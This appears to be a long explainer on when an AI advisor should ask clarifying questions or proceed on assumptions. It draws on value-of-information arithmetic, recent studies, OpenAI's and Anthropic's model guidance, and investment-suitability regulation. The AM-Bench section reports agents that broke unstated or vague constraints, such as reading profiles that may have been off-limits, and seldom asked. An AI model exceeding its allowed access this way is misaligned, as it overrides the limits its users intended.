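REVOIR did nearly as well as the method that always asks, with a tenth of the questions. It beat that method only when it also had examples of what other people prefer, which gave it better starting guesses.

These results come from the best version, which kept a separate probability for each preference. A version that weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33.0% without examples, slightly less than a model that reasoned in the ordinary way (36.8%). Both versions used the same rule for choosing between asking and acting, so much of the success came from how the model tracked its guesses. An advisor to the clinic would probably do better to estimate the budget, the deadline and the tolerable disruption separately than to imagine five complete types of clinic.

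On the factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for clarification less often as they raised its reasoning effort, and rarely at any setting above "low". Its accuracy improved only slightly and inconsistently. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into improving its answer to whichever reading of the question it had already chosen. The other models they tested in this way were also small and cheap, so the largest models may behave differently.

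When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, it outperformed every method that asked questions, because its long answers covered several readings at once. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions. The graders did not penalise length, which makes this approach look better than it is, but it can suit an advisor when there are only a few possibilities. Recommending one system for each of two price ranges may take the owner less effort than answering a question about money. The approach stops working when budget, deadline and risk each have several possible values, because the client would have to read dozens of combinations.

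### Why reducing uncertainty isn't enough

Many methods choose questions by information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and tossing a coin that nearly always lands heads has much less. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after hearing the answer.

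Asking the owner whether they want invoices by email or by post has zero information value, because every booking system can send them either way and the answer would change nothing. An advisor that ranked questions by information gain would still ask this before asking about the budget. If the owner is equally likely to want email or post, the answer removes one bit of uncertainty, whereas asking about the budget, when the chance of a low one is 70%, removes only 0.88 bits.

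The two measures can conflict even for a single question. The table shows the budget question at different starting probabilities, with the same payoffs as before.

| Chance of a low budget | Best system without asking | Value of a true answer | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Small | 2.5 | 0.29 bits |
| 70% | Small | 15 | 0.88 bits |
| 50% | Small | 25 | 1.00 bit |
| 29% | Large, by a hair | 34.8 | 0.87 bits |
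| 5% | Large | 6 | 0.29 bits |

The advisor is most uncertain when it puts the probability that the clinic is poor at 50%, but the question is worth most at about 29%, where the two systems look equally good. The advisor is equally confident at 5% and 95%, yet the question is worth more than twice as much at 5%, because giving a poor clinic the large system loses 120 points, while the opposite mistake loses 50. Neither information gain nor a confidence threshold accounts for this difference.

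Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built and tested a version of REVOIR designed to increase certainty rather than produce a good reply. With Llama 3.1 8B and final answers, this version asked up to nine questions per conversation and never scored above 0.54. The original reached 0.55 with between five and six questions.

Information gain can still be a useful signal for training a model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded it for questions whose answers made the customer's true goal look more likely. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent completed 14.9% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 15.4% it completed with no questions. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent completed 17.8%.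 The reward probably works because a customer's goal consists mostly of details that the task needs, so there are few questions like the one about invoices.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model with a reward that is closer to the value of information, because it measures how much the client's reply raises the probability of the correct final answer. A second reward teaches the model to ask when a request is ambiguous and not when it is clear. They tested this on questions about financial tables, some of which did not specify the year. Without training, Qwen2.5 7B asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and 33% of the ambiguous ones. After training, it asked on 26% of the clear questions and 87% of the ambiguous ones.

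### What a question costs the client

The calculations for the clinic took the cost of a question as given. Counting questions is the simplest way to measure it, but some are much more annoying than others. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of attention cost, the time and effort that questions take from the client:

attention cost = Σ (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

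The sum covers every message in which the advisor chooses to ask the client for a detail, a confirmation or a response to a suggestion. It excludes requests that the task's rules require, such as identity checks. A separate language model scores each message from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer is likely to be. Reading effort is 1 minus the readability score divided by 20, and avoidability is 1 minus the usefulness score divided by 10. Each message adds 1 plus these two values to the sum, up to a maximum of 3 units. For example, a message that scores 16 for readability and 8 for usefulness adds 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units.

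By this measure, a question is useful if the task requires the answer, the client can supply it, and the advisor can't find it in the conversation or look it up. Asking the clinic's owner when the current contract ends would score badly if the contract were in a folder the advisor could open.

To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted the more tiring conversation almost as well, at 73.6%, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, at 56.7%. People evidently mind avoidable questions more than long ones. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, though, and might have felt differently about interruptions to their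 own work.

The main experiment limited how many times a model could ask the customer for details. Eight models handled retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks for simulated customers who revealed details only when asked. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 times per session.

| Limit | Cut in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 73% | 49% |
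| Two messages | 52% | 71% |
| Three messages | 36% | 80% |

The models kept 86% to 94% of their total task reward under these limits, but they could earn much of that reward without asking anything. The last column counts only the reward that asking added, and a limit of one message lost about half of it. The limits applied to messages rather than to individual questions, and each message contained about two questions.

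Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on how much clients value their attention. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a limit of three questions benefits clients who would give up more than about two reward points, on a scale of 100, to save one unit of attention. Simply instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on clients' attention by only 16%.

Models differed far more in the quality of their questions than in the quantity. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A strict limit on questions makes sense for a model that asks poor ones, but it would deprive GPT-6 Astra's clients of useful ones. By the study's estimate, GPT-6 Astra did best with a limit of two or three questions, and most of the other models did best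 with a limit of one.

Having a model review its questions before sending them also helped, as long as it kept a record of what the client had already said. At the same limits, this cut the demand on the client's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that choosing questions only to increase certainty can make results worse. They added a filter adapted from Dong and colleagues' method to three GPT models under the same limits. The filter approved a question if the answer was likely to make the model surer of one interpretation. With the filter, the models asked questions that the scoring model rated less useful, and they earned 4.5 fewer reward points. The result is weaker evidence against choosing questions by the value of information, because the filter didn't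 estimate how much an answer would improve the final result.

The shopping tasks show why an advisor shouldn't be judged only by how little it bothers people. Each shopper had about seven unstated requirements, and even with no limit, the models uncovered only 31% of them. A clinic owner might appreciate an advisor that asks few questions and still end up with the wrong system.

### When to ask

The value of an answer falls as work proceeds, because the advisor may already have acted on the wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

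value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

C is the share of the advisor's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If the budget question was worth 15 points at the start, and 60% of the actions since then have depended on a guess about the budget, the answer is now worth at most 6 points, and possibly less because undoing work also takes effort.

To measure the decline, Gulati and colleagues removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a set point during the work. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs. The scores below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The first two rows come from short tasks with software tools, and the third from repairs to real code.

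| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| A constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value by the halfway point. Information about which data to use lost value more gradually, but models that received it at the very end did worse than models that never received it. Information about constraints held its value best, and receiving it late was still better than not receiving it. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

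The finding about constraints rests on only 31 combinations of task and model. On the software-tool tasks, knowing the constraint made no difference even at the start, so those results can't be used to judge when to ask. The constraints were also rules and thresholds for software, and a programmer who learns of one late can usually rewrite the code, whereas a clinic can't as easily recover a deposit or a week of lost bookings. For budgets and deadlines, an answer is likely to lose value suddenly when the advisor commits the client to something.

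Three models that could ask questions at any time did not choose well when to ask them. Each worked through 100 sessions drawn from seven simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, but it is worth checking whether the newer ones also start work first and ask later.

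An advisor should sometimes read the client's files before asking a question, because a few minutes of reading may answer it. An advisor to a clinic, for example, should open the contract and invoices first, then ask about whatever is still missing before it draws up a shortlist. It should certainly ask before it books a demonstration or signs anything.

### Questions that clients can answer

A question is worth its calculated value only if the client can give a reasonably accurate answer. A price range is easier to give than an exact budget, and value-of-information analysis suggests dividing the ranges where the recommendation would change. If the suitable products change at $300 and again at $600 a month, the advisor needs to know only whether the clinic can pay less than $300, between $300 and $600, or more than $600. Finer divisions would make the owner think harder without changing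 the recommendation. Ranges also help the advisor by limiting the possible answers. Dong and colleagues restricted their models to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because a model can then work out beforehand what it would do with each answer.

Many owners couldn't say how urgent a new booking system is, but they could say whether they need it running within a month, within three months or at no particular time. A question about the event that creates the deadline, such as the end of the present contract, is often even easier to answer, since the owner can look up the date.

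The advisor should also give its reason for asking. Zhang and colleagues' model scores, among other qualities, whether the client can tell what the advisor needs and why. For the clinic, half a sentence is enough: "The systems that would suit you change at about $300 a month, so could you pay more than that?" Giving the reason can reassure an owner who is discreet about money. It also lets the owner correct the advisor if the reason is mistaken, for example if a grant will cover the software and the monthly price hardly matters.

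Each question should deal with one matter. The scoring model gives lower scores to messages that bundle several requests, although the study did not test whether bundling led to worse answers. Sending two separate messages interrupts the client twice, but "What can you spend, and by when, and how much disruption could you put up with?" invites an answer to whichever part is easiest. The advisor should start with the matter most likely to change its recommendation, since the answer may settle the others. For example, if an owner can pay only $300 a month, there may be only one suitable system, which takes two weeks to install whatever the deadline.

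Some clients will answer a question with "just go with your best guess". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had their simulated client brush off a fifth of the questions this way, and REVOIR remained the most accurate method when its answer was final. Dong and colleagues argue that clients should always be free to decline a question. An advisor that gets such a reply has to proceed on an assumption, and should tell the client that it is one.

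## When to proceed on an assumption

An advisor that goes ahead without an answer can act on a guess without mentioning it, tell the client what it has guessed, or give a separate recommendation for each possible answer. The clinic's owner would see a quite different reply in each case.

An advisor that assumes a first-year budget of $5,000 without saying so might reply, "I recommend the small system. It costs $280 a month and takes two weeks to install." The owner can't tell from this reply that the advisor assumed a budget. For all the owner knows, the large system has a serious fault, or the advisor never looked at it. An advisor can't state every assumption, such as that the clinic has an internet connection. Leaving an assumption unstated works when nearly every client would agree with it or a mistake would do little harm, but not when clients differ in ways that would change the recommendation.

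An advisor stating the assumption would write: "I've assumed you can spend up to $5,000 in the first year, so I recommend the small system. If you can spend more, the large one would probably suit you better." The second sentence gives the owner a reason to correct the figure. A stated assumption fails if the owner doesn't read it, which is likely if it is the ninth of fifteen at the end of a long report. It also fails if the owner has no budget in mind and takes the $5,000 as expert opinion on what a clinic should spend.

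A conditional recommendation would be, "If you can spend less than $5,000 in the first year, choose the small system. Otherwise, choose the large one." An owner who is private about money doesn't have to reveal the figure. The recommendation doesn't help if the owner doesn't know whether the clinic can spend $5,000. When several constraints are unknown, a list of every combination soon becomes too long to read. But many combinations usually lead to the same recommendation, so the advisor can often give that recommendation and name the exception: "Choose the small system unless you can spend more than $5,000 and wait two months for installation."

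An agent can't order both systems, but it can start the work both would need. It could export the patient list, check which accounts package the clinic uses and ask both suppliers for a trial. It needs to know the budget before it signs a contract.

### What agents do when a limit is missing

A silent assumption is dangerous because the work can appear to go well, as it did in AM-Bench (October 2026) when Huang and colleagues left out the constraints. Each of their 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, had one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (software that supplies a model with context and manages its use of tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

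When the constraints were vague or missing, completion fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. When the goal was vague or missing, completion fell by 57.2 points, though most runs still kept to the constraints. An agent with an unclear goal is therefore likely to leave the job visibly unfinished, while one with unclear constraints usually delivers something.

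| Instructions | Task completed | Constraints kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The vague versions are more revealing because they still hinted to the agent that a limit existed. In one scheduling task, the vague instructions prohibited clearly secret material but described the tools for reading profiles as resources for the job. A cautious assistant might have asked whether the profiles counted as secret, but a reasonable person could also have taken the description as permission, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low compliance. The result shows how often an agent breaks a limit when it acts on a convenient reading of it.

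The two GPT-5.6 models' task completion rates were 5.7 to 6.9 points higher without the constraints than with them. Similarly, an advisor can more easily find an excellent booking system for a clinic if it ignores the price.

The agents seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the questions that agents did ask, but estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run that asked with the same system's results under full instructions. This raised success from zero to just 3.2% where the constraints were missing, and from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing. These gains imply that agents asked in at least 24% of runs with a missing goal, but in no more than about 10% of runs with missing constraints. The estimate is generous to asking because it assumes that one question would have recovered everything the instructions left out.

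How often an agent asked depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A company that wants its advisor to ask about budgets may therefore need to change the harness as well as the model.

AM-Bench applies to budgets only by analogy, since its constraints were mostly permissions and access rules. An agent can guess some of those from convention, because few employers want software to open files of passwords, but it has no similar basis for guessing that a particular clinic can pay $300 a month. However, comparing prices is an obvious reminder that money matters, so a model doing that might ask about a budget more readily than about a permission.

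### Who loses when the advisor assumes a typical client

When a client hasn't stated a budget, deadline or risk tolerance, the natural assumption is whatever most clients would want. This serves typical clients well but unusual ones badly, while asking takes time from everyone. Whether to assume or ask therefore depends partly on how the advisor weighs the harm to unusual clients against the time everyone would lose.

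Suppose 95 of every 100 clinics that ask for a booking system have a low budget. With the payoffs used earlier, a question that loses 5 points isn't worth asking on average. But the loss from not asking falls entirely on the five clinics with high budgets, which each lose 50 points when they get the small system.

An advisor that cares only about the average would choose the policy that minimises this sum:

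average loss = Σ (share of clients in each group × loss to a client in that group)

The table compares four policies using more invented figures. Reading a stated assumption takes 0.5 points of effort, and reading a conditional recommendation takes 1.5. If the advisor states a wrong assumption, four in five high-budget owners notice it, and correcting it loses them 3 points.

| Policy | Loss to a low-budget clinic | Loss to a high-budget clinic | Average loss |
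|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 0 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Stated assumption | 0.5 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Conditional recommendation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Question | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Proceeding on an assumption without stating it is better on average than asking, as long as fewer than one clinic in ten is unusual, but for the unusual clinics it is ten times worse. Stating the assumption removes most of this conflict, because typical owners only have to read an extra half sentence and most unusual owners can object.

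Stating the assumption has the lowest average loss here only because most owners notice when it is wrong. If fewer than about 64% of the high-budget owners noticed, the conditional recommendation would have the lower average loss. For the high-budget clinics, the conditional recommendation is already much better, as long as their owners know what they can spend.

One argument for minimising the average loss across clients is that a client who didn't know whether they were typical would choose the same policy, because it gives them the lowest expected loss. But many clients know they are unusual. Someone whose income is irregular, or whose clinic serves a remote area, may differ from the typical client in task after task, so their losses don't even out. Stereotyping causes a similar problem, but an advisor can cause this one without using any information about the client.

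The risk of a wrong guess also grows with the number of details a client leaves unstated. If a task has ten such gaps, and the typical guess for each is right for 95% of clients independently of the others, an advisor that silently fills all ten will get at least one wrong for about 40% of clients.

Asking a question is easier to justify if the advisor remembers the answer. If the clinic's owner gives a budget once and the advisor uses it in ten tasks, the 5 points of trouble from answering come to half a point per task, the same as reading one stated assumption. This works only if the budget stays accurate for all ten tasks.

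### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published the newest edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent. A client who leaves out the budget creates such a situation.

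According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new edition in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request and consider other evidence of what the person wants. If the request is ambiguous, it should cover all the possibilities where it can, which for the clinic would mean a conditional recommendation. It should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed. The new edition, at least as he describes it, gives no formula for weighing a wrong assumption against a needless question.

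The previous year's advice to look for actions that are sensitive to assumptions is close to the idea of value of information, because a different answer would change such an action. For example, the budget affects the choice between two booking systems but not whether to export the patient list.

In a passage of the new edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model may raise considerations that could change the person's mind, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made. By the same reasoning, an advisor that predicts an owner would accept a $5,000 budget doesn't yet have the owner's consent to spend it.

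Another part of the new edition could encourage a model to leave its assumptions unstated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how a model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should not overgeneralise from this context or let it override the details of the request, and should where possible work it in "silently or naturally". That is sensible for a client's preferred tone or spelling, but if an advisor silently relies on a budget remembered from last year, the client has no chance to say that it has changed.

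OpenAI's rules are stricter for agents. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a principle, added in September 2025, that compares an agent to a consultant working under a "Scope of Work", a document that sets out what the consultant will do for the client. The agent may act only if the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the permitted actions, the subgoals and the costs. If the clinic's owner has seen the price of the small system and replies "go ahead and set it up", the owner has presumably agreed to the subscription. It is much less clear that the owner has agreed to a $900 fee, shown only at checkout, for transferring the patient records.

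A second principle from the same update is that agents should prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. While the budget is still a guess, a monthly plan would fit this principle better than a yearly one, even if the yearly plan is cheaper per month.

In October 2026 OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from "root" level, where nobody can override it, to "user" level, a change Mowshowitz regrets. In the earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025), users can override a user-level default only explicitly, whereas context alone can override a guideline. If that distinction still applies, a client can tell an agent not to worry about side effects, but the agent can't infer that permission from the client's hurried tone.

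In its current constitution for Claude, published on 22 January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to consider three things when interpreting a person's request. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the person wants from the exchange, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the deeper aims behind the request. Background desiderata are implicit standards a response should meet, which the person might not mention even when asked about their goals. Anthropic's example is a programmer who would rather Claude didn't switch programming languages.

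The clinic owner's immediate desire is the name of a booking system. The final goal is a clinic that keeps its patients and pays its staff, and an affordable monthly price is one of the background desiderata. Asking "What are you trying to achieve?" is therefore a poor way to discover the budget, because the owner would probably answer with the final goal and leave the money out again.

Anthropic's constitution says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants, and should ask when the ambiguity is genuine. It also says that asking more clarifying questions than necessary in simple agentic tasks would make Claude annoying and less useful. The same list includes helping with a "watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". An advisor that silently assumes a low budget and leaves the better systems off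 the shortlist does something very similar, even with good intentions.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on much, including the danger of deciding for people what they really want. They differ mainly in how they guide a model. OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority and sets out who can override each one. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and rely on Claude's judgement, and thinks firm rules make most sense when mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes critical. Mowshowitz thinks the October edition, if anything, widened this difference.

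OpenAI also names costs among the things a user must agree to, while Anthropic's list of what Claude should attend to doesn't mention money. Suppose an agent setting up the clinic's new system finds it needs a $40 add-on. Under OpenAI's principle, the agent has to consider whether the owner has agreed to that cost, at least implicitly. Under Anthropic's guidance, it would consider whether the owner would want the add-on and whether it really needs to ask another question. Anthropic's approach would probably lead to fewer interruptions but more unexpected charges. The agent should stop and ask about a $4,000 contract under either approach.

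These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and neither company claims that its models always follow them. The GPT-5.6 models in AM-Bench came out before the October edition, so their results can't show whether the new guidance works.

### Keeping and revising an assumption

An advisor may have to rely for weeks on an assumption made in the first message. Over that time, the advisor can lose track of the assumption, start treating it as fact, or keep it after the client's situation has changed.

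An advisor can lose track of a client's limit because the message stating it has been dropped from the model's context. OpenAI (2025) explained that ChatGPT may drop part of a conversation that is too long for the model to process, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages, and that the user may not know which parts remain. The owner's first message, which mentioned $300 a month, may be among the dropped parts. Huang and colleagues recommend that the harness keep the requirements available whenever it assembles a model's context. For an advisor, that means storing the client's constraints separately and supplying them again with each request.

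Even an advisor that rarely forgets the budget is likely to do so at some point in a long exchange. If it respects the budget in 98% of its replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 55% chance of respecting it in 30 replies in a row.

The advisor can also exceed a limit gradually, through a series of small suggestions. Suppose the owner starts with a $250-a-month system and asks for ideas to improve it. The advisor suggests text reminders, then online forms, then a waiting list. Each adds $25 a month, bringing the total to $325. The advisor needs to check the cost of the whole plan against the budget after each change, not just the cost of the latest addition.

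An advisor that keeps repeating an assumption can start to treat it as a fact. It might write "I've assumed you can spend up to $5,000" in its first reply and "your $5,000 budget" by its tenth, though the owner never agreed to the figure. OpenAI's 2025 ordering of authority gives authority to the user's messages but none to the assistant's own. An advisor that followed this ordering would need the owner to confirm the figure before treating it as the owner's instruction, however often the advisor had repeated it.

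If a client doesn't object to an assumption, that is evidence the assumption is correct, but its strength depends on whether the client would have noticed a mistake. Suppose an advisor is 70% sure that a clinic has a low budget, and says so in the opening sentence of its advice. If 80% of high-budget owners would object, hearing no objection raises the probability of a low budget to 92%. If the assumption is buried in an appendix, where 10% of high-budget owners would notice it and object, hearing no objection raises the probability to 72%. In the second case the advisor has learned almost nothing, so it should ask for confirmation before acting on the assumption.

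When the client gives a new limit, it should normally replace the old one. OpenAI (2025) told its models that a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same source if the two conflict. When it was unclear whether the user had changed the subject, the models were to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, considering cues such as the time between messages. So if the owner sets a $300 monthly limit on Monday and asks about staff training on Tuesday, the limit probably still applies. If the owner comes back six months later to ask about a second clinic, the advisor should check whether the limit still applies.

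When the client's budget changes, the advisor has to recheck any advice that depended on the old figure. Suppose the clinic wins a grant and can now spend $8,000 in the first year. An advisor that only updates the figure will still recommend the small system, because it ruled out the large one in the first week. It also has to reconsider the options that the old budget excluded. It may have to revise the timetable too, since the large system takes longer to install, but the advice on exporting patient records can stay as it is.

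A short record makes such revisions easier. For the clinic, it might contain the following:

| Constraint | Current value | Where it came from | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year budget | $5,000 | Advisor's guess from an old invoice | Choice of system, amount of training |
| Deadline | 31 March | The present contract | Installation date, choice of system |
| Clinic stays open during the changeover | Yes | Advisor's assumption | Order of installation work |

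The third column lets the advisor treat the deadline as firmer than the budget and shows which entries it still needs to confirm. The fourth shows what to reconsider when a value changes. The client should be able to see and edit the record, because they may spot a wrong entry there that they missed in conversation.

The advisor shouldn't list every assumption in every reply, since a client who sees the same list twenty times will stop reading it. It can repeat an assumption when new evidence casts doubt on it, when the client returns after a long gap, or when the next step would be hard to undo. Before signing a contract, for example, the advisor could write: "This commits you to $3,360 over the next year. I've been working from a budget of $5,000, which you haven't confirmed. Shall I go ahead?"

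## Risk tolerance and the capacity to bear loss

Risk tolerance has two parts, the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity to absorb a loss, whereas a budget is a single figure and a deadline is a single date. An advisor can judge one part correctly and miss the other.

Suppose the clinic's owner has $60,000 in savings and asks an AI model how to invest it. The owner enjoys taking risks and wants an aggressive investment, but will need $50,000 of the money in a year for the deposit on new premises. An advisor that knew only that the owner likes risk might put 90% of the savings in stocks. If stocks then fell by 40%, the savings would shrink to $38,400 and the owner would lose the premises.

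The advisor can work out the owner's capacity with simple arithmetic. The owner can afford to lose $10,000, which is 16.7% of the savings. If the plan has to survive a 40% fall in stocks:

largest share in stocks = bearable loss ÷ assumed fall = 16.7% ÷ 40% = 42%

The assumed 40% fall is a judgement, and assuming a 50% fall would lower the limit to 33%. The owner's willingness allows 90% in stocks but their capacity allows only 42%, so the limit is 42%. For someone with $2 million, no plans for it and a strong fear of losses, willingness would set the limit instead. Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, because with 66% in stocks the owner would lose the premises in a 40% fall.

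The same distinction applies to the booking system, where an owner being keen on the changeover wouldn't help the clinic survive if the changeover went badly. But most of the evidence on how AI models handle risk comes from investment advice, where regulators have also specified what an advisor must know.

### Why clients' answers change

The advisor has to ask how much risk someone is willing to take, and the same person often gives different answers. No document records risk tolerance, whereas an owner who doesn't know the clinic's budget can usually find it in the accounts.

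*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) draws on two surveys that asked the same people the same question twice. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale from none to substantial. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it.

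The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had good reason to change their answers. But the average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, so a large shift in one direction can't explain the changes. The Basel–Berlin Risk Study asked people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and asked again six months later, with no crisis in between. Of 171 people, 36% changed their rating by at least two points, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.57.

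A client's stated risk tolerance can vary with their mood, the wording of the question or something they read that morning. Ross and Lo (2026) add in *One Size Fits None* that investors overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. Some clients may have no settled attitude to report, because a person who has never lost a third of their savings can only guess how they would react.

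Facts about capacity are steadier, since the date of the deposit and the account balance don't depend on the owner's mood. An advisor should therefore establish capacity first, because it may make the harder question of willingness unnecessary. If the owner's finances allow no more than 42% in stocks, it doesn't matter whether the owner would accept 60% or 90%. Asking about willingness has value, in the sense used earlier, only if the answer might be below 42%.

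### What the law requires human advisors to learn

In the United States, Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends an investment to someone investing for personal, family or household purposes. The broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile. According to *Regulation best interest* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations (text current to August 2026), that profile includes the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, risk tolerance and liquidity needs (how quickly the customer may have to turn the investment into cash). A broker who asked about all of these would have several chances to hear about the owner's deposit.

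An older rule, FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, covers recommendations that fall outside this regulation. FINRA is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A broker would have to follow its rule when advising the clinic itself, as a company, on investing a reserve fund. The rule lists the same facts and also forbids a broker to recommend a purchase without a reasonable basis to believe that the customer can afford it. FINRA's FAQ on the rule describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. This definition combines capacity and willingness, but a broker who wrote "high risk tolerance" in the clinic owner's file would be right about only one of them.

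Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm that gives investment advice to learn about both the client's risk tolerance and the client's ability to bear losses, and to make a recommendation that fits both. Advice to put 90% of the owner's savings in stocks would fail this test, however willing the owner was to take the risk.

The rules differ on what an advisor should do when the client won't say:

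| Rules | If the client withholds a relevant fact |
|---|---|
| FINRA's suitability rule | The broker can't make assumptions about the missing fact, but can recommend an investment if the other facts give it a reasonable basis |
| US best-interest standards, as the regulator's staff interpret them | The firm should generally decline to advise until it has the information it needs |
| MiFID II | The firm must not recommend anything without the necessary information |

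The middle row comes from *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations*, in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explain the duties of brokers and investment advisers. For the EU, Better Regulation reproduces ESMA's answer about a client who won't fully disclose their finances, which repeats the ban on making recommendations without the necessary information. Such a client can still invest without advice. The firm then has to check only the client's knowledge and experience. If the client won't discuss those either, the firm must warn that it can't judge whether the product is appropriate.

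These rules are stricter than the approach that suits a booking system, where the advisor can often state an assumption and carry on. A US broker whose customer refuses to say when they need the money can't write "I've assumed ten years" and recommend a stock fund on that basis. The strictness makes sense because a client may not discover a bad assumption about risk until the market falls. An AI advisor following the same standard could still explain how the choice depends on when the client needs the money. FINRA's suitability rule doesn't cover such general information, as long as it comes without a recommendation of a particular security.

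Advisors must also check the answers they get. FINRA lets a broker rely on a customer's answers unless "red flags" suggest that they are inaccurate, and tells firms to clarify a customer's objectives when they seem inconsistent. The EU's detailed regulation, which the UK copied into its own law as *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, requires firms to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable, such as asking questions that clients are likely to understand. An advisor has good reason to ask again when a client wants aggressive growth but needs the money in a year.

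### The UK's suggestions for groups

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, estimated in *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Since 6 April 2026, firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer "targeted support", a suggestion designed for a group of similar consumers. According to the FCA's *COBS 9B.1 Purpose*, this lets firms help many people using limited information, without considering everything about each one.

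A firm might define a group of people who have more cash than they need for emergencies and won't need the excess for at least five years, then suggest that they invest some of it in a diversified fund. The FCA's *COBS 9B.4 Design of targeted support service* requires such a firm to specify which characteristics a person must have to belong to the group and which rule a person out. The firm may make assumptions about people in the group only if they are reasonable and it can link them to evidence about people of that type.

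Needing the money within a year would be an obvious reason to rule someone out. The clinic's owner couldn't get the suggestion just by not mentioning the deposit, because the firm has to confirm that none of the excluding characteristics applies. It may ask the client for any information it needs to do so. If it still can't confirm this, then under FCA's *COBS 9B.7 When a firm is unable to provide a ready-made suggestion* it should consider what other support it could usefully offer, which may mean directing the client to full advice. Even when a client fits the group, FCA's *COBS 9B.5 Delivery of targeted support* forbids the suggestion if the firm knows, or ought to know, something about the client that indicates the suggestion may be unsuitable.

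Targeted support is a compromise between assuming that every client is typical and collecting full details from each one. An AI advisor could use the same method without adopting the regime. Before giving the advice that suits most people, it would check the two or three facts that would make that advice harmful. For investments, these would nearly always include when the client needs the money.

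### Do the rules cover chatbots?

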